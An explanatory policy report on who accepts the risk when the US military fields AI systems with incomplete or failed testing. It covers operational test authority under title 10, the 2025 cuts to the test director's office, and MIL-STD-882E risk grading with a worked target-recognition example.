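# Who accepts the risk when military AI is fielded with known test deficiencies

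## What accepting risk means, and who takes part

Armed forces sometimes field an AI system, meaning they give it to units for real use, even though it has failed a test or its testing is unfinished. In the United States, no single office accepts all the resulting risk. One official accepts the safety risk, another accepts the security risk to military networks, another approves production, and a commander decides whether to use the system in battle. Weapons that select and attack targets without further human input also need a separate senior review. Operational testers, who find out whether a system works in combat conditions, advise the people making these decisions but, with few exceptions, do not decide whether to go ahead.

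Risk acceptance here means a recorded decision by an authorised official to proceed despite a known hazard or a gap in the evidence. If a unit uses a faulty system because nobody passed on the test report, it runs a risk that no one accepted. A waiver, by contrast, is an authorised decision that a program need not meet a particular requirement. Waiving a test does not remove the hazard it was meant to detect, and someone may still have to accept that risk.

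The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) now relies on AI when choosing targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. The software generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that volume, a one percent error rate would mean about ten wrong targets a day.

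### What "not fully tested" can mean

The phrase covers four situations, and the official who signs accepts something different in each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air at intervals and uses machine learning to recognise a chemical attack. This example helps to separate the four situations.

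Suppose testers release a harmless simulant and the detector stays silent. It has failed the test, but the official at least knows what the fault is and can ask how often it would matter. If nobody tested the detector in a dust storm, it has no recorded failure there and may look better on paper than a rival that was tested in dust and failed. If the team did run the dust trial, but got three alarms and two misses and cannot tell whether the dust or a loose filter caused the misses, the result is unclear. Finally, the detector may pass every trial, but if all of them took place on a temperate range in spring, a unit in the Gulf would be relying on evidence from different conditions.

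A failed test, a missing test and an unclear result are all test deficiencies. A pass in narrow conditions is a limit, which does no harm while units use the system only in those conditions. If someone uses it in other conditions, the lack of a test for them is a deficiency.

A missing test can be hard to distinguish from an unclear one. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs the Department of Defense's operational testing, defines a test as incomplete if the team loses, corrupts or never gathers required data. Only the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports independently to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, can waive the requirement.

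### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing, done by or for the developer, checks whether a system meets its specification. Engineers use the results to decide what to fix, and managers use them to understand what risks they are carrying. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions, against the threats they would expect to face, to find out whether it would work in combat.

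A system such as the chemical detector can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. If the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that false alarms may then climb until the detector is useless on real missions. The detector would still meet its specification, but soldiers who have to put on masks six times a day for false alarms will soon ignore it.

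The Department of Defense instruction includes this difference in its definitions. It defines operational effectiveness by what "the unit equipped with the system" can do, so a confusing screen or an overtrusting operator counts against the system as much as a bad sensor does. For AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds the questions of whether the user can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to stop it.

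Operational testers are also independent of the organisation that buys the system. Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the service chief. With AI, the test data must be kept separate too, because a developer who saw it could tune the model to it. The manual tells testers to hold back an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and to include examples unlike those used in training.

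Testers produce reports. When the under secretary for acquisition decides on a program, the instruction says that this official "considers" the operational test reports. The guidebook says more directly that accountability for how forces employ an AI system is not a testing function. However, a military department or agency may let developmental testers give a lower-level approval, the accreditation that a machine-learning model or its data needs before a program uses it for a given purpose.

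### Producing, fielding and using a system

Approval to produce a system commits money to buying it in quantity. Approval to field it sends it to units, and can come before approval for full production. A commander decides separately whether to use it in a particular combat operation. Evidence that supports one of these decisions may not be enough for another. Giving a few prototypes to one trained unit, with engineers available to help, carries less risk than fielding the same design across an army.

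The US Department of Defense instruction lists production decisions and fielding decisions separately. For urgently needed equipment that forces can have in under two years, it schedules an assessment after deployment. US law also ties full production of the largest programs to a report from the test director.

These rules developed around hardware, where production is the expensive step and so the natural place for a check. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an AI model that runs on computers the forces already own may involve no meaningful production decision, leaving the decision to field it as almost the only check.

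### The acquisition chain

Authority over buying starts with the program manager, who runs the development and purchase of one system and must report credibly on its cost, schedule and performance. The portfolio acquisition executive is one level up and oversees a group of programs. The next level is the service acquisition executive, the senior civilian in charge of buying for a military department. The Secretary is at the top of the chain, and the under secretary for acquisition makes the main decisions for some programs.

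A Pentagon memorandum of 7 November 2025 replaced program executive officers with portfolio executives. In the law firm Holland & Knight's (2025) summary, these executives answer directly to the service acquisition executive. All major acquisition activities have two years to change over. Congress then put the post into law in section 1732 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which gives portfolio executives authority over the plans, budgets and execution of the programs in their portfolios. Program managers report to them unless a superior directs otherwise. According to an analysis in the defence journal War on the Rocks, the new executives still work within existing service budgets and legal limits.

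The change matters a good deal to the question of who accepts a test deficiency. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which set out the reform in November 2025, gives portfolio executives direct supervision of testing, engineering, and contracting specialists. It calls for technical experts to help reduce the testing required for certification, and returns oversight of testing to the military departments for most programs. It refers to a "mandate to accept more risk" and proposes cash awards for managers whose risk-taking succeeds.

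The case for this arrangement is that delay also causes casualties, since a unit waiting for a better system fights with the old one, and that an executive who sees both the schedule and the test gaps can weigh them against each other. The strategy also states that speed must not compromise technical excellence. But the person responsible for the delivery date now supervises many of the people who would report problems. An award for risks that turn out well also does little to help managers recognize bad decisions that succeeded by luck. The operational test agencies provide some protection because they report to the service chief.

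Portfolio executives and program managers may trade away a requirement within set thresholds, and can take larger trades to a council that includes the operational community. If a detector misses its required range and the program then lowers the requirement, the deficiency disappears from the record even though the detector hasn't changed. Lowering the requirement is sometimes sensible because the original figure was arbitrary, but a later reader of the file may never learn that anyone accepted a risk.

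People who have run military testing and AI programs worry about the pressure to field AI quickly. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that if the US rushes to field AI before China, its forces would find out on the battlefield that systems do not work as intended. Two former test directors, writing in War on the Rocks (2025), asked the Pentagon to reinvest in testing, with new tools alongside experienced staff. Neither argument is against fielding AI quickly. Kane and Chaudhry, too, think the Pentagon should have removed many of the barriers it has now removed long ago.

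### The command chain

Authority over combat follows a different chain, from the President to the Secretary to the combatant commanders. A combatant commander directs US forces in a region, as the head of Central Command does in the Middle East, or for a function such as cyber operations. These commanders decide which missions their forces use a system for, under what restrictions, and with how much human checking. They do not normally approve its purchase, and they may inherit a deficiency that someone in the acquisition chain accepted months earlier for reasons the commanders never saw.

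Service chiefs, such as the Chief of Staff of the Army, shape requirements and ensure that their service trains its people and equips its units. They also receive the operational test agency's report, so a chief may know more about a system's faults than the commander who will use it. As chiefs, though, they do not command forces in combat, and the acquisition chain approves a program for production. A chief's willingness to equip a unit with a system is therefore not a judgement that the system is fit for a particular strike.

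The two chains meet at the Secretary, who cannot personally weigh every test report. Some duties have no clear owner in either chain. The President signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 in June 2026. One of its four pillars is assurance, which means that AI systems should be reliable, controllable and compliant with the law. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum does not assign responsibility for that work to any office or direct any money to it.

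### Why test evidence on AI expires

A signed test report works well for a product that stays the same. An artillery shell that passed its test last year is, barring corrosion, the same shell today. This is also true of some AI. The Department of Defense guidebook treats AI whose rules were written by hand as ordinary software that needs no special test methods. A signed report works less well for machine learning, in which a model learns its own procedure from a large number of examples.

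A trained model's behaviour depends on the data it receives. If the training images came from one desert in summer, the test results are weak evidence of how the model will perform in a snowy forest. Very small changes in input can also produce sharply different outputs, and testers may be unable to repeat a failure because they cannot recreate the exact input that caused it. Test results can become outdated even if the model stays the same, for example when the enemy repaints its vehicles or a unit fits a new camera.

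Rare failures are also hard to detect in testing. If a system fails at random in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, forty trials without a failure rule out only rates above roughly 7 percent. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, which they will not when an enemy searches for inputs that fool the model.

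For most weapons, engineers can avoid this arithmetic because they can infer what happens between tested conditions. An aircraft that flies well at two nearby altitudes will almost certainly fly well between them, and where behaviour does change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, engineers can predict the change from physics. The guidebook says that for most machine learning no theory predicts where the abrupt changes lie. Bad results can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, even far from its edges. Standard test designs assume smooth behaviour between the tested points, so they tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. It is also hard to write a limit that a commander could obey, because it would have to list scattered combinations of light, angle and background instead of a simple threshold such as "Do not fly above 40,000 feet."

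Testers have partial remedies. They can search deliberately for failures, using each result to choose the next test, and can sometimes prove mathematical bounds on a model's worst errors. Designers can also pair the model with a simpler, more dependable one and add a monitor that switches to the simpler model when the original looks unreliable. This lowers the risk, but the monitor and the switch also need testing.

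Updates undermine the evidence more directly. The Department of Defense manual notes that retraining a model, even on the same data, can produce a different model. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may also change its behaviour. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that a single software update could set off a cascade of failures in tightly linked weapons networks.

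Generative models, which produce text or images and can take on tasks that nobody trained them for, are the hardest case. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that such constant change makes obsolete the practice of testing a system once and deploying it indefinitely. The manual on operational testing of AI, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, and the developmental guidebook left most of the subject to later editions. When an official accepts the risk of a generative model, the missing test may therefore be one for which neither document prescribed a procedure.

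Under the manual, testing of the systems it covers continues after fielding. Testers must make it possible to detect promptly when incoming data drift from the model's training data, and must support ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops. The program manager writes the criteria that trigger new operational testing. If those criteria are loose, a system can change a great deal without new operational testing while the original risk acceptance stays on file.

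## What operational testers can and cannot stop

Operational testers can delay a large US weapon program, but they cannot end one. Their power comes from two sections of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Section 139 creates the office of the test director, and section 4171 ties the testing of major programs to the decision to buy them in quantity. Congress set up the office in 1983. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces that decision to years of failed weapons, among them the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. (DOT&E is the office's abbreviation.)

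The President appoints the test director from civilian life with the Senate's consent. The President can remove the director, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can take a concern straight to the Secretary without anyone's permission. The officials who buy weapons have no authority over the director or the staff. The director can see any department record the work requires and can send observers to any operational test.

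Although the director is independent, section 139 makes the director an adviser. If operational testing of a major weapon reveals a safety problem, the director must make sure the program manager learns of it in time to consider it, but cannot order a fix. Congress also bars the director from running developmental testing. The director may therefore read about a fault that engineers found early but have no authority over it until operational testing, when most of the design is settled.

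### From the test plan to full production

The director's strongest power comes from section 4171, which bars anyone from starting operational testing of a major program until the director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. Suppose the chemical detector described earlier belonged to a major program, and its team proposed twenty trials, all in mild weather. The director could withhold approval until the team added dust and heat. Until then, the program could not enter full production, because it must complete the test first.

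The director also decides how many copies of the system the program must buy for testing. The program pays for the tests from its own budget, so every extra trial takes money as well as time from the program manager.

The manufacturer's employees are not allowed to help conduct the test unless the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat as well. This exception could be broad for AI. If the manufacturer's engineers will work alongside the unit in wartime and correct the model when its performance drops, they are allowed to do the same during the test. This makes the test realistic, but nobody learns how the system would perform without them.

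When testing ends, the director writes a report giving an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. "Suitable" means roughly that a unit can keep the system working in the field. The two opinions are separate because a weapon can fail a thorough test, and the director may be unable to tell whether it works if the testing was thin.

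Under the U.S. Code, the opinion on effectiveness covers only the items "actually tested". Once a vendor retrains a model, the opinion no longer covers the version troops are using.

The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the defence committees of Congress. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but may not edit it. They must have the report before the Pentagon makes its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batch that supplies test articles and gets the factory started.

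The program must finish its testing and the committees must have the director's report, but the requirement is met even if the director concludes that the weapon is ineffective. Section 4171 also doesn't oblige the official who approves full production to answer the director's criticisms. Congress learns of those criticisms before the Pentagon commits to buying in quantity and can respond by cutting the money, but if it does nothing, the program goes ahead.

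### Operational use before the report

The Pentagon can also send a system into operational use before the director has reported. Under section 4171(b)(5), if the Pentagon decides on operational use, or releases money to buy the system, before the final decision on full production, the director must send the report to the Secretary and Congress "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Congress added this provision in October 2006, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*.

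In that case, the director reports on a system that troops may already be using. If testing is incomplete, the most useful part of the report is a list of what nobody has tested. Congress gave the director a loose deadline but did not specify who accepts the risk in the meantime. Subsection (b)(5) does not identify the official who decides on early use, or require that official to sign for the gaps or give a reason.

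Section 4171 is stricter about simulation. A program cannot meet the requirement for completed testing with an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or a review of design documents. A team may still run a million simulated engagements to look for rare failures, far more than it could run on a range, as long as it also tests the system in the field. This is a sensible compromise for AI. A simulator covers only the conditions its designers thought of, and a model that learned in a similar simulator may do well there for the wrong reasons.

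### The missile defence interceptors

Two years before Congress wrote subsection (b)(5), the Pentagon had already fielded a major system whose testing was unfinished. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system fires interceptors from silos in Alaska and California to destroy the warheads of long-range missiles in space. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, aimed to have the first working capability in September 2004.

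In February 2004 GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress) reported that no component due for fielding by the deadline had been flight-tested in the form the Missile Defense Agency would deploy. The agency did not plan to demonstrate a critical radar, Cobra Dane, in flight tests before the deadline, and it had not yet tried its three-stage boosters in a planned intercept.

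In another report that year, GAO recommended independent and realistic operational testing of each block, or batch of capability, that the agency fielded. The Pentagon replied that it did not have to carry out formal operational testing before full-rate production. This was a fair reading of the rules, but they did little to constrain a system of this kind. Missile defence needs only dozens of interceptors, so the agency could field them for years without reaching the stage that required formal operational testing.

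Crews installed the first interceptors in Alaska in the summer of 2004. By December 2005 the agency had fielded 10 of a planned 20, but GAO found that the system's performance was still unverified because flight tests had been delayed. SpaceNews later reported GAO's finding that the initial interceptors needed "extensive and expensive" retrofits. A similar problem halted production of an enhanced version, and the cost of confirming that version's capability rose from $236 million to $1 billion.

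The country had no other defence against long-range missiles, so officials could still reasonably prefer an unproven one to none. The government treated the initial capability, which GAO described as the first step of a national priority, as a limited defence that the agency would improve over time. But nobody could say how much protection it gave, so officials could not weigh its failure rate against the threat.

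Congress extended section 4171 to missile defence in December 2017, so an element of the system may no longer go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. This change would probably not have stopped the 2004 deployment, since the Pentagon could have treated 10 or 20 interceptors as a low-rate batch. The amendment changed only subsection (a), which requires completed testing. Subsection (b), which covers the director's approval of the test plan and the report to Congress, applies to an element only if it also counts as a major program.

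### Which AI these rules miss

Section 4201 of title 10 defines a major program mainly by its expected cost. That made sense for ships and aircraft, because dangerous programs were usually expensive. An AI model that ranks targets can cost far less than a frigate and influence many more decisions to use force. If the model falls below the cost threshold, the rules in section 4171 do not apply automatically.

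Programs can fall outside the requirement to complete testing before full production for reasons other than price. The requirement covers weapon systems, and officials may class software that recommends targets as something else. It may not apply to an updated model for a system already in full production. Rapid acquisition routes, such as the "middle tier" for prototypes and quick fielding, have their own procedures.

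The test director can close much of this gap by designating a program as major, regardless of its cost. Designation makes the program subject to test plan approval and a report to Congress. The table shows how the provisions of section 4171 apply.

| Program | Director must approve the test plan | Full production must wait for completed testing | Full production must wait for the report to Congress |
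|---|---|---|---|
| Major weapon program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller program that the director designates as major | Yes | Not expressly, but the report follows the testing | Yes |
| Missile defence element that is not a major program | No | Yes | No |
| Other AI program | No | No | No |

An AI program in the last row may still go through operational testing. The director sets testing policy for the whole department, and the services have their own test agencies. But section 4171 does not hold up the program if that testing is inadequate or late.

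In December 2025, Congress required the director of operational test and evaluation to assess three named efforts in the annual report, according to notes to the statute in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. They include the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data between forces, and the command and data architecture for homeland missile defence. If either goes through the Pentagon's software acquisition route, the director must assess it under a new alternative testing pathway. War on the Rocks noted that the same law makes certain software and fast-moving programs eligible for this pathway but does not guarantee them access. The pathway could suit AI models that change often, but how much protection it gives will depend on whether the director can still insist on a test that program officials oppose.

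### The cuts of 2025

Designating more AI programs for oversight requires staff to read their plans and watch their tests. But on 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found the office performed redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

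The best staffing figures come from GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*. The units in its staffing table had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Press counts differ, partly because some include unfilled posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 126 posts before the cuts, of which 106 were filled.

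The recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment team went from 10 posts to 5 and back to 9, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to 4 and had regained only one by January. The office also lost its senior deputy directors. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), their rank had made them the equals of two-star generals in dealings with the services' buyers.

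The list of programs under the director's oversight also shrank. It held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. Some of the drop was ordinary turnover, since GAO found that programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The director also judged that others no longer needed oversight. The office was still more stretched than before. Dividing the programs by the civilian posts in GAO's table gives about three programs per post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, although some of those posts are administrative.

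In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of rapid, or middle tier, programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Some of its action officers, the staff who follow individual programs, told GAO they feared the services could use the middle tier route to avoid operational testing. GAO did not report that any service had done so.

Action officers also told the auditors that they now had more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Their account deserves some caution because their office has lost most of its staff, which gives them a reason to stress the damage. The auditors themselves concluded that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing, but they did not identify a fielded system that had failed in use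 or harmed anyone as a result.

With fewer people examining tests, some shortfalls may go undocumented and never reach an official who could accept or refuse the risk.

Hegseth has defended the wider policy as a trade-off. Announcing the acquisition reforms in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That reasoning is sound when the main danger to troops is that a good weapon arrives late, but weaker when the weapon may not work, because operational testing is how the Pentagon would find out whether combat risk had fallen.

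In December 2025, Congress responded by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. It also protected seven testing activities, including the cyber assessment program, from cuts through September 2027 unless the Secretary sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. The amended text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* also lets the director hire outside research centres to help with oversight, after Hegseth's memorandum had ended contractor support. The same law gave the director a duty to ensure that testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system, and it is unclear how far that duty will limit an independent tester.

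On 30 July 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is plausible because AI can easily combine scattered facts from thousands of pages, but the reports were unclassified and copies were already in circulation. POGO has put up its own archive and argues that the removal appears to break the law. Section 139 requires the director to give Congress a version free of distribution controls, and POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to publish the reports it must submit to Congress.

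Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August 2026, asking him to reverse the cuts and restore the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also put 26 questions to the Pentagon, with answers due in two weeks. Among other things, they asked what risk the department was "currently assuming" by reducing oversight in each area of warfare, and how it would ensure adequate testing of the programs that had left the list. They called the added risk significant and unnecessary, a political judgement that GAO's audit did not make. Their question about what risk the department has taken on is still reasonable, because a department that has deliberately accepted a risk should be able to describe it.

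### Whether testers should have a veto

If Congress gave the test director a veto, an unfavourable report would block full production, and perhaps fielding too. Supporters can point out that portfolio executives answer for delivery dates, while the test director has none to meet. Missile defence also gives reason to doubt that advice is enough, since GAO's warnings came months before the first interceptors went into their silos and did not stop the deployment. When a warning comes at the end of operational testing, the program already has a factory running and people whose careers depend on it, so officials have every reason to call a serious fault fixable.

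Testers do not answer for the harm caused by delay. A director who approved a weapon that later failed would take the blame, while few people would trace a soldier's death to a weapon the director had held back. Over time, that would push any director towards refusing. The director's opinion also leaves out whether the new system is better than what the unit has now, which a commander needs to know. Suppose a model for spotting drones misses one in five. The director might well call it ineffective, but if soldiers with binoculars miss half, the unit is safer with the model. Since 2017, the services have been able to send Congress a comparison with the older equipment alongside the director's report.

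A veto could also make the reports less candid. The director can be blunt today partly because a bad finding does not by itself stop a program. If it did, program offices would fight over each sentence, and a Secretary would have more reason to weaken the office. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported that the cuts were partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the proposed national missile shield. Albon relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon gave different reasons. Whatever the motive, Hegseth removed two-thirds of the civilian posts in GAO's table with one memorandum. A legal veto would be of little use to an office that lacked the staff to establish that a weapon had failed.

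There appears to be no published count of programs that entered full production after an unfavourable report, or of how often the faults in those reports later hurt troops. Individual cases are weaker evidence than they seem. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the Air Force decided in 2025 to buy the ARRW hypersonic missile, which it had moved away from after a series of unsuccessful early tests. But early flight failures are common in missile development, and engineers may have fixed the causes. A researcher could compile a proper count from the director's annual reports, which is another reason to keep them public.

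Present evidence supports requiring an official to respond to the director's report more strongly than it supports giving the director a veto. Congress could require whoever fields a system despite an unfavourable or missing report to sign a statement that lists the deficiencies and explains why fielding it is better than waiting. The decision would stay with an official who has to weigh the effects of delay, and the director's findings would be harder to ignore. For most AI programs, this would achieve little unless the director first designated the program as major and had enough staff to examine its tests.

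## How safety risk is graded and who signs

For accidents, the Pentagon already requires something close to the signed statement that section 4171 lacks. Before a program exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the risk, and graver risks require a more senior official. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how to grade the risk. The department's instruction *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) specifies which officials must accept it.

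In September 2021 the Pentagon chartered a working group to recommend whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that technical staff had identified 62 gaps, and that any revision would come in stages, as 882F and then perhaps 882G. Neither appears to have come out. In June 2026 GlobalSpec's standards catalogue still listed the 2012 standard, with one amendment, as current (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). Green noted in slides for a 2023 defence conference that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning, so programs have to grade AI with a method written for hardware and conventional software.

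### Severity, probability and the matrix

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident (a "mishap" in the standard). Engineers grade each hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is.

An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical accidents include those that could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. An accident is Marginal if the worst likely result is a lost day of work or a loss of $100,000, and anything less is Negligible. The Catastrophic category has no upper limit, so a fault that could kill one soldier has the same severity as a fault that could sink a ship.

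Probability has five levels, from Frequent down to Improbable. A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when engineers have removed the hazard altogether, not when they have reduced it through training or warnings. The Department of Defense standard describes the levels in words, but numbers are preferred when a program has representative data. An appendix suggests the thresholds in the table below. These are guidance, and a program may instead count accidents per flight hour or per missile firing, as long as it records the definition it used.

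| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

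The boundaries are conventions. Slides from the NDIA, the defence industry's association, show that the drafters revised the matrices in early 2005 and planned further changes for that summer. Military departments can approve their own versions. The probability levels are also oddly uneven in width, which matters for AI. Remote covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, while Probable and Occasional each cover only a tenfold range.

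### The signers

Under the Department of Defense engineering instruction, the program manager accepts Medium and Low risks, and an official at program executive officer level accepts Serious risks. High risks go to the service acquisition executive, whom the instruction calls the "component acquisition executive", or to the Pentagon's acquisition executive. In a joint program, the signers come from the lead military department or agency.

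For Serious and High risks, the user representative must also concur before the official signs. When a program fields a system, the user representative is the command or agency that represents the system's users in the Pentagon's requirements process. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people exposed. The representative must be a peer of the signer, so a colonel could not represent the users when the service acquisition executive accepts a High risk.

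As the standard is worded, a user representative can block acceptance of a single hazard's risk by refusing to concur. Congress has never given the test director that power over a weapon. The standard's rules for appointing the representative are out of date because they rely on the Pentagon's old requirements process, which ended on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Programs should therefore confirm who holds the role before they need a signature.

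Officials who decide on fielding must also address the status of every Serious and High risk. They have no such duty for Medium risks, so a hazard that engineers grade as Medium may never come up outside the program office.

### What a signature covers

An official must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, whether in a combat unit or in a trial of a prototype that could injure the soldiers testing it. The standard ties each acceptance to a particular version of the hardware and software and to a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or fielding. Accepting a risk for a two-week trial with engineers standing by therefore does not cover a brigade using the system at war. The government must keep the record of the version and the supporting documents for the life of the system.

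The Department of Defense standard defines software as computer instructions and the data that enable a computer to do its work. By that definition, the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned in training) are part of the software, so retraining the model changes the software version even if nobody edits the code. The program office must consider the change, and needs a new risk acceptance if it finds a new hazard or a higher risk. If its review is cursory, it will probably miss both and not seek a new acceptance.

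Before anyone signs, engineers are supposed to reduce the risk, starting with the most effective measures. Ideally they choose a design without the hazard. If they can't, they should prefer altering the design, then adding a device that interrupts the accident, then adding a warning. Procedures and training come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical. This matters for AI because the cheapest fix for an unreliable model is often a procedure that tells the operator to double-check its output.

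### A worked example: target recognition

Suppose an army is buying a small guided munition with software that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. The hazard is that the software mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one and the munition kills the crew. Because the accident could kill, its severity is Catastrophic, so who signs depends only on its probability.

Testers run 500 trials that resemble real engagements and see no misidentification. By the arithmetic given earlier, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, or 0.6 percent here. A munition is used only once, so this is also the bound over its life. At that bound, the probability is Occasional and the risk is High, so the service acquisition executive must sign.

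After 5,000 clean trials, the bound falls to 0.06 percent. The probability level becomes Remote and the risk level Serious, so an official at program executive officer level can accept the risk.

Suppose the army puts the same software into a vehicle-mounted sensor, and gunners fire at whatever it marks as hostile. Each sensor makes 100 identifications before the army retires it. At 0.06 percent per use, the chance of at least one fatal error over a sensor's life is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^100, or about 6 percent. That chance is graded Probable and the risk High, so the decision goes back to the service acquisition executive, even though the software and the test results are the same.

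| Use of the software | Clean trials | Upper bound per use | Upper bound over item's life | Probability | Risk | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition, used once | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% | Occasional | High | Service acquisition executive |
| Munition, used once | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer level |
| Sensor, used 100 times | 500 | 0.6% | about 45% | Frequent | High | Service acquisition executive |
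| Sensor, used 100 times | 5,000 | 0.06% | about 6% | Probable | High | Service acquisition executive |

Testers would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower the sensor's risk to Serious. Lowering the munition's risk to Medium, where the program manager could sign, would take about 3 million, which few programs could reach through field testing alone. The munition's grade stays the same between roughly 3,000 and 3 million clean trials, so a program manager who wants a more junior signer has no reason to pay for the extra tests.

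One failure may not change who signs either. If the munition makes one fatal misidentification in 5,000 trials, the upper bound rises to about 0.095 percent, which is still just within Remote. A second raises it to about 0.13 percent, which makes the risk High.

All of this assumes that the program uses the upper bound, but the Department of Defense standard does not set a confidence level, so a program could use the observed rate instead. With no failures in 500 trials, that rate is zero, and an optimistic engineer might call the probability Improbable. The risk would then be Medium, and the program manager could accept it without the user representative's concurrence. The upper bound is much easier to defend, because under the observed rate a program with no failures in ten trials would get a better grade than one with a single failure in 5,000.

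Grading risk per item can also hide the total risk. If the army buys and uses 10,000 munitions, a rate of 0.06 percent would mean six fatal errors. The standard does describe the Remote level for a whole fleet, as one where an accident "can reasonably be expected to occur". The signer ought to see the expected number of deaths as well as the Remote grade.

### When field conditions differ from the test

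The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose testers ran all 5,000 trials in clear weather, but the unit deploys to a place where one engagement in ten happens in snow. If the software misidentifies friendly vehicles 5 percent of the time in snow, the overall failure rate is at least 0.5 percent, about eight times the bound the official relied on. The probability of a mishap with the munition is then Occasional rather than Remote, and the risk is High.

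The standard requires an official to accept the revised risk if accident reports or user feedback after fielding show that a risk is higher than the program thought. For the munition, the service acquisition executive would have to sign and the user representative would have to concur again. But the standard sets no deadline for the new signature and does not require units to stop using the system in the meantime, so commanders decide whether to keep using it.

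It also relies on someone noticing the failure. When a friendly vehicle is hit, the survivors may not know whose munition hit it, let alone that snow confused the software. Accident reports may take a long time to arrive, so a program would do better to compare field conditions with the test conditions as soon as the unit deploys.

### The separate method for software

The worked example treated software like a mechanical part, which engineers can run many times while they count the failures. The Department of Defense standard states that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. It therefore also requires programs to use another method, which sets how much analysis and testing the software needs.

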